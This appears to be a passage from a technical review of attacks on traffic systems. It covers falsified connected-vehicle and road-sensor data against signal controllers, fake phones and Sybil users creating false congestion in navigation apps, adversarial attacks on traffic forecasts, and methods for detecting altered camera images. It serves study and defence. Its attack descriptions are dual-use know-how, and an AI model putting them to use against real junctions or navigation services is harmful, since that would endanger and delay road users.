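The attacker in the 2018 study could run I-SIG's planning software, which is publicly available, but commercial suppliers usually keep theirs secret. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the test with an attacker who could only receive the messages that vehicles and signals broadcast. The team included several researchers from the 2018 study.

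The attacker trained a simple model to imitate I-SIG. When this model controlled the simulated junction, total delay was only 1.5% higher than under the real software. One false vehicle in each planning round raised delay by 19%, and up to ten raised it by 23%. The single vehicle reported a late arrival, while the larger groups only increased the number of approaching vehicles. This suggests that the reported arrival time mattered more than the number of false vehicles.

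The 19% increase is much smaller than the 66.7% in the first study, but secrecy may not be the main reason. Huang and colleagues used a different junction with a maximum green of only 30 seconds. Their attacker also tried to maximize the change in signal timing rather than the delay. I-SIG still planned two stages in this version, so the original weakness remained.

### False data from sensors in the road

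Most adaptive and actuated junctions detect vehicles with sensors rather than relying on data from connected vehicles. In 2018, members of the same University of Michigan group simulated false sensor data at a junction with four phases. Under actuated control, the worst of 80 attacks hid vehicles on one phase and added false ones on two others, which raised total delay to about six times normal. The mildest attack reduced delay by 5%, because hiding cars on two quiet left-turn phases gave busier traffic more green time.

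Under adaptive control, the worst attack added 34%. The adaptive controller planned as many phases as it needed to serve every vehicle, so it did not have I-SIG's two-stage limit. It also used data from the whole approach, while the actuated controller responded only to vehicles near the stop line.

The Michigan researchers also simulated six actuated junctions along Plymouth Road in Ann Arbor. Hiding vehicles on one main-road phase cut its green to the minimum every time. Within an hour, the queue had spread back to three more junctions.

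Some real sensors of the time accepted false data. Cesar Cerrudo of the security company IOActive examined Sensys Networks' wireless sensors, which detect vehicles from beneath the road surface. Dark Reading's *Researcher Finds Potholes In Vehicle Traffic Control Systems* reported from his talk at a hacking conference that the sensors sent their data unencrypted and that the equipment did not check where it came from. Cerrudo tested an attack on his own devices from a drone more than 650 feet (about 200 metres) up, according to IOActive's *Hacking US (and UK, Australia, France, etc.) Traffic Control Systems* (2014). In Seattle, New York and Washington, he only listened to installed sensors to confirm that they had the same flaws, so he did not measure any effect on traffic.

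The manufacturer replied that the sensors did not need security because they did not control traffic lights. The US government took the flaws more seriously in CISA's *Sensys Networks Traffic Sensor Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2014), but expected false data to have only "limited influence" on signal timing. The advisory also announced software updates that let the receiving equipment authenticate sensor data.

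StateScoop reported that Cerrudo found sensors in San Francisco still unencrypted a year after his first tests. This does not show whether the city had installed the update. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading data, while authentication lets the receiver reject false data, and a sensor can have authentication without encryption.

### Which false readings a camera could produce

No one appears to have tested I-SIG with altered camera images, but a camera could supply some of the same false data to a similar planner. An extra vehicle would be the easiest to fake. One false detection box near the stop line could trigger a phase that the planner would otherwise skip, wasting at least the minimum green time.

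A single false box could also make the software report a queue that isn't there, if it measures queues by the distance to the last stopped vehicle. A box 60 metres back in an empty lane would then count as about eight cars. I-SIG's estimate of unconnected vehicles fails for the same reason. Software that counts each vehicle separately would add only one.

The I-SIG attacker could not hide other vehicles from the controller, because one connected car cannot stop the others from sending messages, but an attack on a camera might. If it hid every vehicle on the side road, a planner that skips phases without requests would leave those drivers at red, and an actuated junction might do the same, unless engineers had set that phase to recall.

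A false late arrival would be much harder to produce with a camera. Traffic cameras detect vehicles up to about 100 metres away, compared with more than 300 metres for vehicle radio, according to Shen, Wan and colleagues in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour covers 100 metres in about six seconds. To take 40 seconds, it would have to travel at about 5.6 miles per hour. The attacker would therefore need a false box that moved slowly and steadily from frame to frame, while published attacks on detectors mostly produce boxes in the wrong places or with the wrong labels. However, I-SIG reads vehicle positions only once per stage, so the false track would not have to last the full 40 seconds.

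A camera cannot report a car beyond its field of view, and an altered image does not give the attacker a valid vehicle certificate. For these reasons, Shen and colleagues, who include three of the original I-SIG researchers, propose using cameras and other roadside sensors to check vehicle messages. Their software compares each reported position with the observed one when the car is within the sensors' range. Beyond that range, it uses the movement of the car in front to estimate where the car should be.

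In simulation, this check caught at least 95% of the false vehicles, with a false alarm rate of up to 7%. It still worked when sensor error was three times the normal level. But those errors were random, and the method relies on the roadside sensors being trustworthy. An attacker who could alter both the vehicle messages and the camera images might make them agree.

### What green-time limits do to the worst case

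Because green times were limited, no I-SIG attack could hold a light green indefinitely. In the 2020 retest, each phase had to last 5 to 30 seconds, plus 4 seconds for the change to the next. A main-road stage with two successive phases could therefore take 18 to 68 seconds, so even a perfect attack could add at most 50 seconds to the side road's wait in each cycle.

Queues can still grow over many cycles within these limits. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a minimum green of 7 seconds clears two vehicles per lane. If three arrive in every cycle, the queue grows by one each time, until it blocks another lane or the previous junction. The left-turn lanes in the 2018 study filled up this way, although every green was within its permitted range.

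The protection also depends on the controller's software working properly. Gao and Liu (2026), in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, tested three conventional controllers, including Open Controller, which the City of Helsinki helped develop and which has run in field trials there. When a sensor continuously reported vehicles on one phase, Open Controller left a conflicting phase without a green for 600 seconds, the full length of the test. Once the researchers corrected the software, that phase got its green after 28 seconds.

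In another test, a very brief request could lock the controller in its current phase. A momentary false detection might therefore have a lasting effect, although tracking software would often filter it out first. Gao and Liu ran the controllers on computers rather than at a junction. They did not include the conflict monitor, but it does not respond to long red lights anyway.

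## False congestion and rerouting: from 99 phones to whole networks

A badly timed signal delays drivers already at the junction, while false reports of congestion can send drivers onto other roads. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert slowly pulled a handcart with 99 smartphones through the streets of Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam where there was none. Each phone had its own SIM card and Google account, so the phones looked to Google's software like 99 separate travellers moving at walking pace. On *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), a web page about the work with a text by Moritz Ahlert, Weckert describes turning a green street red on the map and so steering cars onto another route.

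The demonstration showed that slow-moving phones could register as slow cars on Google's live map at the time. Weckert and a small group did it on a single day without a rehearsal, and others later repeated it, in one case with only 20 phones, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). Google did not dispute the result. It replied that it could tell cars from motorcycles in a few countries but had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon", quoted in The Next Web's *Artist fakes Google Maps traffic jam with 99 phones*.

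Weckert published no traffic counts, so the demonstration did not show how many drivers changed route. The evidence he offered in Vice's *This man created traffic jams on Google Maps using a red wagon* was a "subjective feeling" that an hour or two in one place had been enough to change the traffic. A red line on a map may divert few drivers if most are not using the app, or if the alternative route is even slower.

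A software error in September 2026 provides better evidence that drivers follow a wrong map. Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open, and sent drivers down a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that residents of three Perthshire villages could not get out, and *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes days of major traffic problems. But a false closure influences drivers more strongly than a false jam, because it removes the road from their options instead of making it look slower.

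Google also shows incidents that drivers report, such as crashes and roadworks. A report normally expires if no other driver confirms it, which limits the harm from a false one. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a failure of this safeguard in October 2026, when old reports stayed on the map for hours or days in some areas.

*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) describes software scripts that posed as phones and misled the navigation app Waze, so an attacker doesn't need a cart of real phones. At the time, app companies had no widely used way to verify a phone's reported location.

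### How camera readings reach route advice

A city's traffic centre typically collects readings from cameras and other vehicle sensors. Its staff or software may use these to post travel times and warnings on message signs above main roads. A false vehicle count from a camera could therefore lead to a false warning, and every passing driver would see it, including those who don't use a navigation app. An operator who looked at the live video before posting the warning would probably notice that the road was clear, but an automatic travel-time display might have no such check.

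Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, showed 1,000 people a picture of a sign announcing a closed road, and 97% rated their likelihood of following it at 6 or more out of 10. Of 3,301 people shown a text message about an accident, 89% gave a rating that high. Survey respondents may overstate how likely they are to comply, and drivers have more choice when a sign announces a delay than when it announces a closure.

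Navigation services rely mainly on phones. Google calls anonymised location data from Maps users its "most critical" source for travel times and speeds, and also lists local transport departments as a source. A false camera count could reach Google through such a department, but the company does not say how much weight it gives the departments' data or whether they include camera counts. Hundreds of phones moving at normal speed on a busy road would contradict a false queue. When a road has few phones, Google relies more on past traffic patterns, which a camera error today would not change.

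A brief false reading should most affect advice about roads close to the driver. Live data cannot show what a road will be like in 20 or 50 minutes, so Google combines them with historical patterns to forecast conditions later in the trip.

### A false delay on two roads

A small example shows how a false delay affects traffic once drivers believe it. Suppose 1,500 vehicles choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 + x/100 minutes and Road B takes 15 + x/100 minutes, where x is the number of vehicles on that road.

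With honest information, drivers switch roads until neither is quicker. If a is the number of vehicles on A, this happens when

10 + a/100 = 15 + (1,500 − a)/100,

which gives a = 1,000. Both roads then take 20 minutes, and the total is 30,000 vehicle-minutes.

Now suppose every driver believes A is d minutes slower than it is. Traffic then settles where the false time on A equals the true time on B, which leaves 1,000 − 50d vehicles on A.

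| False delay on A (minutes) | Vehicles on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Change in total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | – |
| 2.5 | 875 | 18.75 | 21.25 | −1.0% |
| 5 | 750 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 500 | 15 | 25 | +8.3% |

A false ten-minute delay on A leaves that road half empty and crowds B. A false delay of 2.5 minutes shortens total travel time because the split produced by accurate reports did not minimize it. Each driver compares only their own travel time on the two roads and ignores the delay they cause to others. One more vehicle adds a hundredth of a minute to the trip of everyone on the same road. At the split produced by accurate reports, this adds about 10 minutes to the other drivers' combined travel time on A but only 5 on B. Moving a driver from A to B therefore saves the others about five minutes in total and barely changes that driver's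 own travel time. The false delay discourages drivers from using the overused road, as a toll would.

A false delay of d minutes on A changes the total travel time by 50d² − 250d vehicle-minutes. The total is lowest when d is 2.5, and false delays above 5 minutes increase it. The benefit also depends on which road the false delay is reported for. A false delay of 2.5 minutes on B would push more drivers onto A, which is already overused, and raise the total by 3.1%. If the two roads were identical, accurate information would already divide the traffic in the best way, and any false delay would increase the total.

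Google researchers have tested a similar principle on real streets, using Google Maps to reroute a small share of drivers in ten US cities and spread traffic more evenly, according to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes the news site SFGate. *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (Smith, 2026) reports that some drivers got slower routes but congestion fell. Unlike Google's planned rerouting, an attacker's false delay would reduce congestion only by accident.

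A misled camera at one junction would probably cause only a small false delay. A false queue of 20 vehicles in a lane would take 43 seconds of green to clear, by the rule of thumb given earlier. Even with some waiting at red, route-planning software might add only a minute or two to the road's estimated travel time. To fake a ten-minute delay, an attacker would probably have to mislead cameras at several junctions or make the software report a serious incident.

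### When only some drivers believe it

If only some of the 1,500 drivers believe there is a ten-minute delay, the effect depends on what the rest do. They may keep to their usual road, as people might on the first day of an attack, or they may know the true times, perhaps from another app, and take whichever road is quicker. The table gives the change in total travel time, assuming that the same share of each road's usual drivers believe in the delay.

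| Share of drivers who believe the delay | Others keep their usual road | Others know the true times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.0% | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | +4.0% | −1.0% |
| 50% | +8.3% | 0 |
| 60% | +8.3% | +4.0% |
| 67% or more | +8.3% | +8.3% |

When few drivers believe the false congestion report, well-informed drivers can cancel out its effect completely. Road B carries 500 vehicles when everyone has accurate information. If up to 500 believers move to B, informed drivers take their places on road A, and every trip still takes 20 minutes. If more than 500 move, B carries more vehicles than it normally would, and no informed drivers are left there to switch to A.

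Some drivers can lose time even when total travel time doesn't change. When half the drivers believe the false delay and the others know the true travel times, the total stays at 30,000 vehicle-minutes, but the drivers who believe the delay spend 22.5 minutes on the road and the others spend 17.5.

*Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) derives a more general rule for two identical roads. For small lies, the added travel time grows with the square of compliance, a measure of how much drivers rely on the advice and how strongly they react to it. Halving compliance would cut the added time to a quarter. The rule does not apply directly to roads A and B, because they differ and a small lie can reduce their total travel time.

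### Attacks on traffic forecasts

False sensor readings can cause forecasting software to mispredict traffic for the coming hours. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models* (Poudel and Li, 2021) used hourly vehicle flows from 150 road sensors in Los Angeles, collected over 18 months. Each prediction model received 12 hours of readings from all the sensors and predicted the next 12 hours.

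The black-box attacker in this study could submit any input and see the resulting forecast. Poudel and Li used 9,157 pairs of inputs and forecasts to train a substitute that imitated each model. They then calculated which changes to the readings would most increase the substitute's error, and tested the same changes on the original model. They limited the changes to a fifth of the readings' standard deviation.

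Two of the targets, DCRNN and GCGRNN, are neural networks that learn how traffic at one sensor relates to traffic at others. Linear regression predicts each sensor's flow as a weighted sum of its earlier readings. The historical average uses only flows from the same hour and weekday in previous weeks. The table gives each model's typical forecast error, in vehicles per hour, under the stronger of two attacks.

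| Model | Error before | Error after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCGRNN | 530 | 670 | 26% |
| DCRNN | 770 | 1,186 | 54% |
| Linear regression | 1,870 | 1,917 | 2.5% |
| Historical average | 935 | 935 | 0 |

Poudel and Li conclude that the simple models are more robust, but the percentage increases in error overstate the robustness of linear regression. The attack moved its forecasts about as far as it moved GCGRNN's, and its percentage increase was small mainly because its error was already large. Even under attack, GCGRNN had a smaller error than either simple model had without an attack.

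The historical average was immune to the attack because it doesn't use current readings, just as a fixed-time signal is immune to false camera data. For the same reason, it would fail to predict the effects of a crash that happened an hour ago. It could still be a useful fallback for a city that used DCRNN, whose error under attack was larger than the historical average's.

The attack would be hard to carry out against a traffic centre because the attacker would need to query the forecasting model thousands of times and then change readings across the whole sensor network. Fooling one camera would change only that camera's readings. The experiment also measured only forecast error, and no real or simulated drivers chose routes using the altered forecasts.

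### False alerts and false users in simulated cities

Waniek and colleagues simulated how false alerts could affect a day of traffic in Chicago, with more than five million trips. The alerts told drivers to avoid ten stretches of road. When half the drivers obeyed, 9.28% of all drivers had a longer trip and 7.33% a shorter one. When the ten stretches were chosen at random, 5.49% had a longer trip and 5.57% a shorter one.

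Some trips became shorter because obedient drivers left room on the roads they avoided. Waniek and colleagues also point to Braess's paradox, in which closing a road can speed up traffic because it stops drivers from taking routes that slow everyone down. But the number of trips that took at least an hour longer rose from about 1,100 when a quarter of drivers obeyed to 29,300 when three-quarters did.

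The simulated drivers in Chicago took the shortest route by distance and did not respond to live traffic, because updating millions of fastest routes every minute would have required too much computing. A real navigation app might steer some drivers away from the new jams, so the simulation could overstate the longest delays.

A newer simulation includes a navigation app that does respond to traffic. In *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025) used a model of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles a day, half of them connected to the app. They ran 54 attacks that varied in target, duration and time of day. In each, fake users reported very slow traffic on selected roads.

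The false users made up about 3% of all app users but 76% of those on the targeted roads. For drivers who avoided a targeted road, travel time rose by an average of 20% on the part of their journey that changed. This figure does not measure the effect on traffic across Ingolstadt. Travel times for drivers who still used the targeted roads showed no clear trend.

Genuine users made the attack harder. On roads without them, one false user could be enough to divert a driver, while the roads with genuine traffic took 4 to 12 false users. This protection can disappear once an attack succeeds, because diverted drivers no longer report normal speeds from the road they are avoiding. An attack that hides a real jam should be easier to correct, because the road then attracts drivers whose phones report the queue.

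Some of the morning attacks reduced the time diverted drivers lost to slow traffic, although their new routes could still take longer overall. The alternative roads evidently had spare capacity then. Effects were generally larger in the afternoon and evening.

The simulated app had no historical data and no defence against false users. A real service with either could be harder to mislead, but Söderhäll and colleagues knew of no commercial navigation service that had introduced any of the detection methods researchers had proposed.

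### What happens when drivers lose trust

Drivers who repeatedly get bad advice may stop following it. Ka and Ukkusuri simulated 200 days of traffic on a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with an attack from day 51 to day 100. Each day, drivers chose routes by combining their own experience with the travel times in an app. The attack made routes through ten central road links look faster than they were, much as a camera that missed a queue might.

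In one version, drivers' trust in the app stayed constant. In the other, trust fell whenever the app's average error exceeded six minutes, and it recovered more slowly than it fell. The table gives the average increase in total travel time during the attack.

| How much faster the targeted routes appeared | Fixed trust | Changing trust |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
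| 100% | 65.3% | 5.6% |

When drivers' trust in the app could change, a moderate falsification did more harm than most of the larger ones because drivers never noticed it. Loss of trust also takes time to reduce the harm. Under the most extreme attack, in which the app showed the targeted routes as taking no time, travel time peaked at 54% above normal before drivers stopped believing the app. In an attack that lasted a single morning, this protection might come too late.

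When that attack ended, traffic returned to normal immediately, but drivers' trust took about 77 days to recover. During that time, they would also have been less likely to follow correct advice about a real accident.

Automated vehicles that rely heavily on the app could make a network more vulnerable. When trust stayed fixed and routes looked 70% faster, raising the share of these vehicles from zero to 100% increased the added travel time from 29.0% to 66.5%.

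The effect also depended on which roads were attacked. When the 30% attack targeted ten randomly chosen links, total travel time was about 1% below normal, which Ka and Ukkusuri treat as no effect. On a larger network based on Anaheim, California, the same attack on central links added only 2.9% to total travel time with fixed trust, partly because fewer routes used those links. The researchers chose the trust settings to illustrate different types of driver and did not measure them in real drivers, so the 77 days are not a forecast for any city.

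### Detecting false travel times

A navigation company could also look for false data before drivers notice the errors. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) trained an attacking program and a detecting program against each other. The attacker had access to every vehicle's position and destination and could add a false delay to any road. The detector received only the reported travel times and could raise an alarm at each step. A correct alarm ended the attack, and the detector was penalized for false alarms.

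The two programs took turns learning the best response to each other. This matters because an attacker who knows what a detector looks for can keep the false delays within the normal range. On Sioux Falls and two smaller artificial networks, the trained detector performed 4% to 34% better than the best alternative defence.

It is unclear how much delay remained. Eghtesad and colleagues write in their results that the detector limited deviations from normal travel time "by" 24% to 38%, but in their conclusion they write that it limited them "to" 34%. The first wording could mean that most of the added delay remained, while the second could mean that travel time was still about a third above normal.

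The simulation probably made detection easier than it would be in a real city. The number of vehicles on each route varied by only 0.05% between runs, while real traffic changes far more with weather, roadworks and football matches. In the simulation, a correct alarm also removed all false data immediately. A real company would first have to work out which reports were false, or fall back on historical averages and road sensors, and an attacker might mislead those sensors too.

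## Detecting altered camera images

A city that runs its own cameras can check the images themselves, earlier than a navigation company, which can look for false data only once they reach it. An input check tries to distinguish altered camera images from ordinary ones, ideally before a false count reaches the traffic signals. Researchers have proposed such checks for about ten years, and many proved much weaker than their first results suggested.

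### Why invisible changes are hard to flag

A person misses a faint change because the altered image looks like an ordinary one. Software also has difficulty detecting the change because the altered image's pixel values are close to the original's. Rain, video compression or a passing cloud can change an image more than the attack does, and an input check must accept images changed in these ways.

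The check is also a calculation on the image, so an attacker who knows how it works can design changes that pass it. Suppose the check gives each image a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The attacker then looks for the change that maximises the model's error while keeping the score at or below the threshold. This makes the search harder, but the attacker has millions of values to adjust and only one more condition to meet. Carlini and Wagner found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that early checks generally failed against attackers who knew of them.

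Software that looks for signs of editing may not help either. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) removed pedestrians from daytime footage recorded by a fixed camera at a real junction in South Carolina. They gave the original and altered frames to three published tamper-detection models, whose accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.55. Guessing would give 0.50.

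Two of the models had an F1 score of about 0.67, which is also what a model would score by flagging every frame when half of them are altered. The F1 score combines the share of altered frames caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Hasan and colleagues confirm that the models flagged many of the original frames too. They think models trained on this kind of editing might do better. The edits were hard to spot because they were plausible, even though the edited regions differed greatly from the originals.

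### What a reliable check would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a link between detecting altered images and labelling them correctly. The theorem concerns classifiers, which give each image a single label. Suppose that, for a certain share of images, a classifier with an input check accepts the unaltered image and labels it correctly, and either raises an alarm or still gives the right label for every altered version within distance ε. It is then possible to build a classifier without an alarm that labels at least the same share correctly under every change of up to ε/2.

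The new classifier receives an image that somebody may have altered by up to ε/2. If the check accepts the image, the classifier uses its label. If the check raises an alarm, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the one it received until it finds one that the check accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed, because the unaltered original lies within this range and the check accepts it. The label must also be right, because any image found this way is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the check rejects every misclassified image within that distance.

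Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 can be used to build a check that works up to ε, although the check will reject ordinary images on which the classifier is not robust.

The proof requires a distance measure in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The largest change to any single pixel value meets this condition. Patches are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, which does not meet it, so the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem also requires the check to accept ordinary images, because a check that rejected every image would catch all altered ones but be useless.

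The theorem does not rule out good checks. A good check would not immediately yield a practical robust classifier, because the search through nearby images would take far too long. But the classifier built from the check would need no more training data than the check did, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing power, seem to limit robust classifiers. A claim about detection at ε therefore deserves as much scepticism as the matching claim about classification at ε/2.

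Tramèr applied this test to 14 published checks. The results for one of them implied a classifier that would be right on 75% of images at a distance where the best existing classifier was right on 30%. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was far better than any in existence, yet none of the papers reported such an advance. Most of the teams had not tested their checks against attackers who knew about them.

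The same steps work for vehicle counts, which are numbers rather than labels, if "right" means, for example, within two vehicles of the true count. If faint changes easily mislead a vehicle counter, a city should doubt any claim that a simple check catches nearly all such changes. In a later theoretical paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved that every learnable classification task has either a defence or an undetected attack that fools all defenders with far less computing power than the attacker. The result does not establish which tasks can be defended.

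### A guarantee paid for with false alarms

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, accept false alarms in exchange for a guarantee. Their check uses the margin, the gap between a classifier's highest score and its second-highest. A small change that just turns "car" into "bus" cannot also make the classifier very sure of "bus", so the margin of the altered image should be small. In symbols,

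margin of altered image ≤ c × L × ε − margin of original image,

where L is the fastest rate at which the scores can change and c is a constant. The check rejects images whose margin is small enough to fit this formula. Because the formula covers every change within ε, knowing about the check does not help the attacker.

For most networks, nobody can calculate a useful value of L, so the check estimates L separately for each image, and the guarantee then covers only some attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the guarantee covered 62% to 83% of attacks, although the check rejected every attack in the main tests. The check also rejected ordinary images, and the share it rejected rose from about 15% to 93% as the limit rose tenfold.

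On larger photographs, the lowest false-alarm rate was 3.6%, but it applies to extremely small changes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measure the total change to an image by squaring the change to each value, adding the squares and taking the square root. Under their limit of 0.1, an attacker can shift about 650 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image by one brightness level each. Shifting every value by two levels, as in the Jaipur example, would produce a total change about 30 times the limit.

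The team also tested attacks designed to evade the check. None succeeded on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on the larger photographs. After the researchers trained the CIFAR-10 classifier on attacked images, false alarms at the highest limit fell from 94% to 32%. This fits Tramèr's result, since making a classifier harder to fool also makes attacks easier to detect.

### Disagreement between two vision models

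Another kind of check gives the same image to two different models. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, combined an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object instead of drawing a box around it. The check counts a match when both models find an object with the same label in roughly the same place. If the models find a and b objects and m of them match, the consistency score is

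C = 2m / (a + b).

With 10 and 8 objects and 6 matches, C is 12/18, or 0.67. A low score triggers the alarm.

The researchers, from the chip company Qualcomm, tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 images filmed from cars. They report the AUC, the chance that a random unaltered image gets a higher consistency score than a random altered one. It was 99.9% for the best pairs and above 85% for all of them. Surprisingly, similar models made the best pairs. An attack on one usually disturbed the other too, but the two then made different mistakes.

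The table shows the results of attacks on one model, on both models, and on both models and the check. Average precision is out of 100 here.

| Image | Average precision, object detector | Average precision, segmentation | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on the object detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Attack on the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
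| Attack on both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Attack on both and on the check | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The informed attacker made the two models agree more often and still ruined both outputs. The AUC remained at 0.95, but the AUC alone does not determine how many false alarms a city would get. If 5% of unaltered images scored lower than every altered one and the rest scored higher, the AUC would be 0.95, but the check would have to flag that 5% to catch any attack. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit discuss this trade-off but give no false-alarm rate for a particular threshold.

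These attacks also caused as many errors as possible, while an attacker at a junction might need only a few. If both models would correctly find 40 vehicles but an attack hides four of them from the object detector, the score is 72/76, or 0.95, which is higher than the table's average for unaltered images. The attacker could hide 16 of the 40 before the score fell to 0.75, a threshold the researchers consider high enough to cause false alarms.

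In a road test, the team drove towards a printed stop sign designed to fool the object detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the check raised an alarm. The sign's pattern did not target the segmentation model or the check.

### Consistency across cameras and time

Checks can also compare several views of the same scene. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on images from a simulated car's three overlapping cameras, taken at two moments a twentieth of a second apart. The network learned to recognise three attacks: blur, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and faint pixel changes that create false objects. On 4,450 test samples, it detected every attack and raised no false alarms.

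The test used the same three kinds of attack as the training, and the attackers did not know about the check. In the published examples, all three views are altered, so the network may have learned what the distortions look like rather than how the views should fit together. An older method that measures image focus had no prior information about faint pixel changes. It caught all the blurred images but classed 59% of all attacked images as ordinary.

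Comparing frames works best against errors that appear in some frames but not others. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs and filmed them from a passing car. In one drive, the software misread the sign the same way in 162 of 163 frames, so a check for sudden changes would have had almost no changes to detect.

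The team therefore proposed a check that examines each image separately. Infrared patterns add shapes and edges to a sign, so the check uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, to count the distinct regions and raises an alarm if there are too many. With a stationary camera, about 2% of attacks got past the check, and the F1 score was 99%. With a camera in a moving car, 25.3% got past and the F1 score fell to 85%.

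The stationary test included only 54 ordinary images, and Zimmer and colleagues chose the alarm threshold using the same images they used to measure success. The best threshold was 22 regions for the stationary camera but 9 for the moving one. They report no test against an attacker who knew that the check counted regions. The check would be harder to use at a junction, because the number of regions would rise and fall with the traffic.

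### 86,400 false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate that is low enough for an experiment can still be too high for a city. If a city checked images from 1,000 cameras once a second, it would make 86.4 million checks a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, staff would receive about 86,400 false alarms a day, or one every second. If somebody altered one camera's video for ten minutes and the check caught every altered image, there would also be 600 genuine alarms, or about one in every 145 alarms that day.

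None of the recent experiments used enough ordinary images to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. Sahu and colleagues tested 1,780 unaltered samples. Even with no false alarms in a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about 0.17% (at 95% confidence), or roughly 145,000 false alarms a day in this city. Keeping false alarms to 20 a day would require a rate of about one in 4.3 million. A city could measure the rate by running the check silently for a few days, since its cameras would supply 86.4 million images a day, nearly all of them presumably unaltered.

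One remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row from the same camera. If errors in successive images were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, and the whole city would get one about every 12 days.

But errors in successive images are correlated. If glare on a wet road causes an error in one image, the glare will probably still be there a second later. The table compares independent errors with a simple alternative in which each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.1% in both cases, and an unbroken run of alarms counts as one.

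| Alarms in a row required | False alarms a day, independent errors | False alarms a day, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86,300 | 8,640 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 7,000 |
| 60 | Practically none | 17 |

When errors persist, waiting for three alarms removes only about a fifth of the runs. Waiting a minute leaves 17 runs, which staff could investigate. An adaptive system that revises its timing every 15 minutes could wait that long, but an actuated junction would already have responded to the false vehicle. The 90% figure is an assumption, and real causes may last much longer. For example, low evening sun can blind every west-facing camera for half an hour, which would cause many false alarms at once.

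Missed attacks also persist. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that attacks on pedestrian detectors at a simulated junction, with the camera 4.5 metres above the road, caused detection failures over many consecutive frames. If an input check misses an attack for a similarly lasting reason, checking again a second later adds little. Partly for this reason, Dela Cruz and Santos (2026) argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that researchers must test surveillance systems over time and across sensors, rather than judge them on single frames.

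### What a fixed camera adds

Most of these experiments used images from cameras on cars, where the view keeps changing. A traffic camera looks at the same place all day, so software can store pictures of the empty road in different light and compare each new frame with them. If the object detector reports a car where the image still matches the empty road, the detection is probably false. The comparison is less useful for detecting the faint alteration itself, because a cloud changes the brightness of the road by far more than two levels.

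A known background can also help an attacker. The edited video from South Carolina looked convincing partly because a fixed camera provides earlier views of the same spot without the pedestrian. Comparing such a frame with an image of the empty road would not reveal the edit.

Comparing vehicle counts from several cameras can reveal an altered image, because a vehicle that enters a stretch of road must either leave it or still be there. Suppose one camera counts 30 vehicles entering and another counts 12 crossing the stop line at the other end. If no vehicles have parked or turned off, 18 should be in between. If a third camera shows only five there, at least one of the three counts is wrong. To evade this check, an attacker would have to keep all three counts consistent.

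Small errors add up in such a calculation. If the entry camera misses 2% of vehicles and the exit camera misses none, the balance will be wrong by 12 after 600 vehicles. The software therefore has to reset the balance whenever it can confirm that the road is empty, but a busy road may not be empty for hours. Side streets and car parks add more errors.

Tracking allows a similar test with a single camera. A vehicle that disappears in the middle of a lane, with nothing blocking the camera's view, should raise suspicion. But if an attack hides a vehicle from the moment it enters the picture, the software never starts a track for it, and this test cannot detect the attack.

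### Loops, radar and phones

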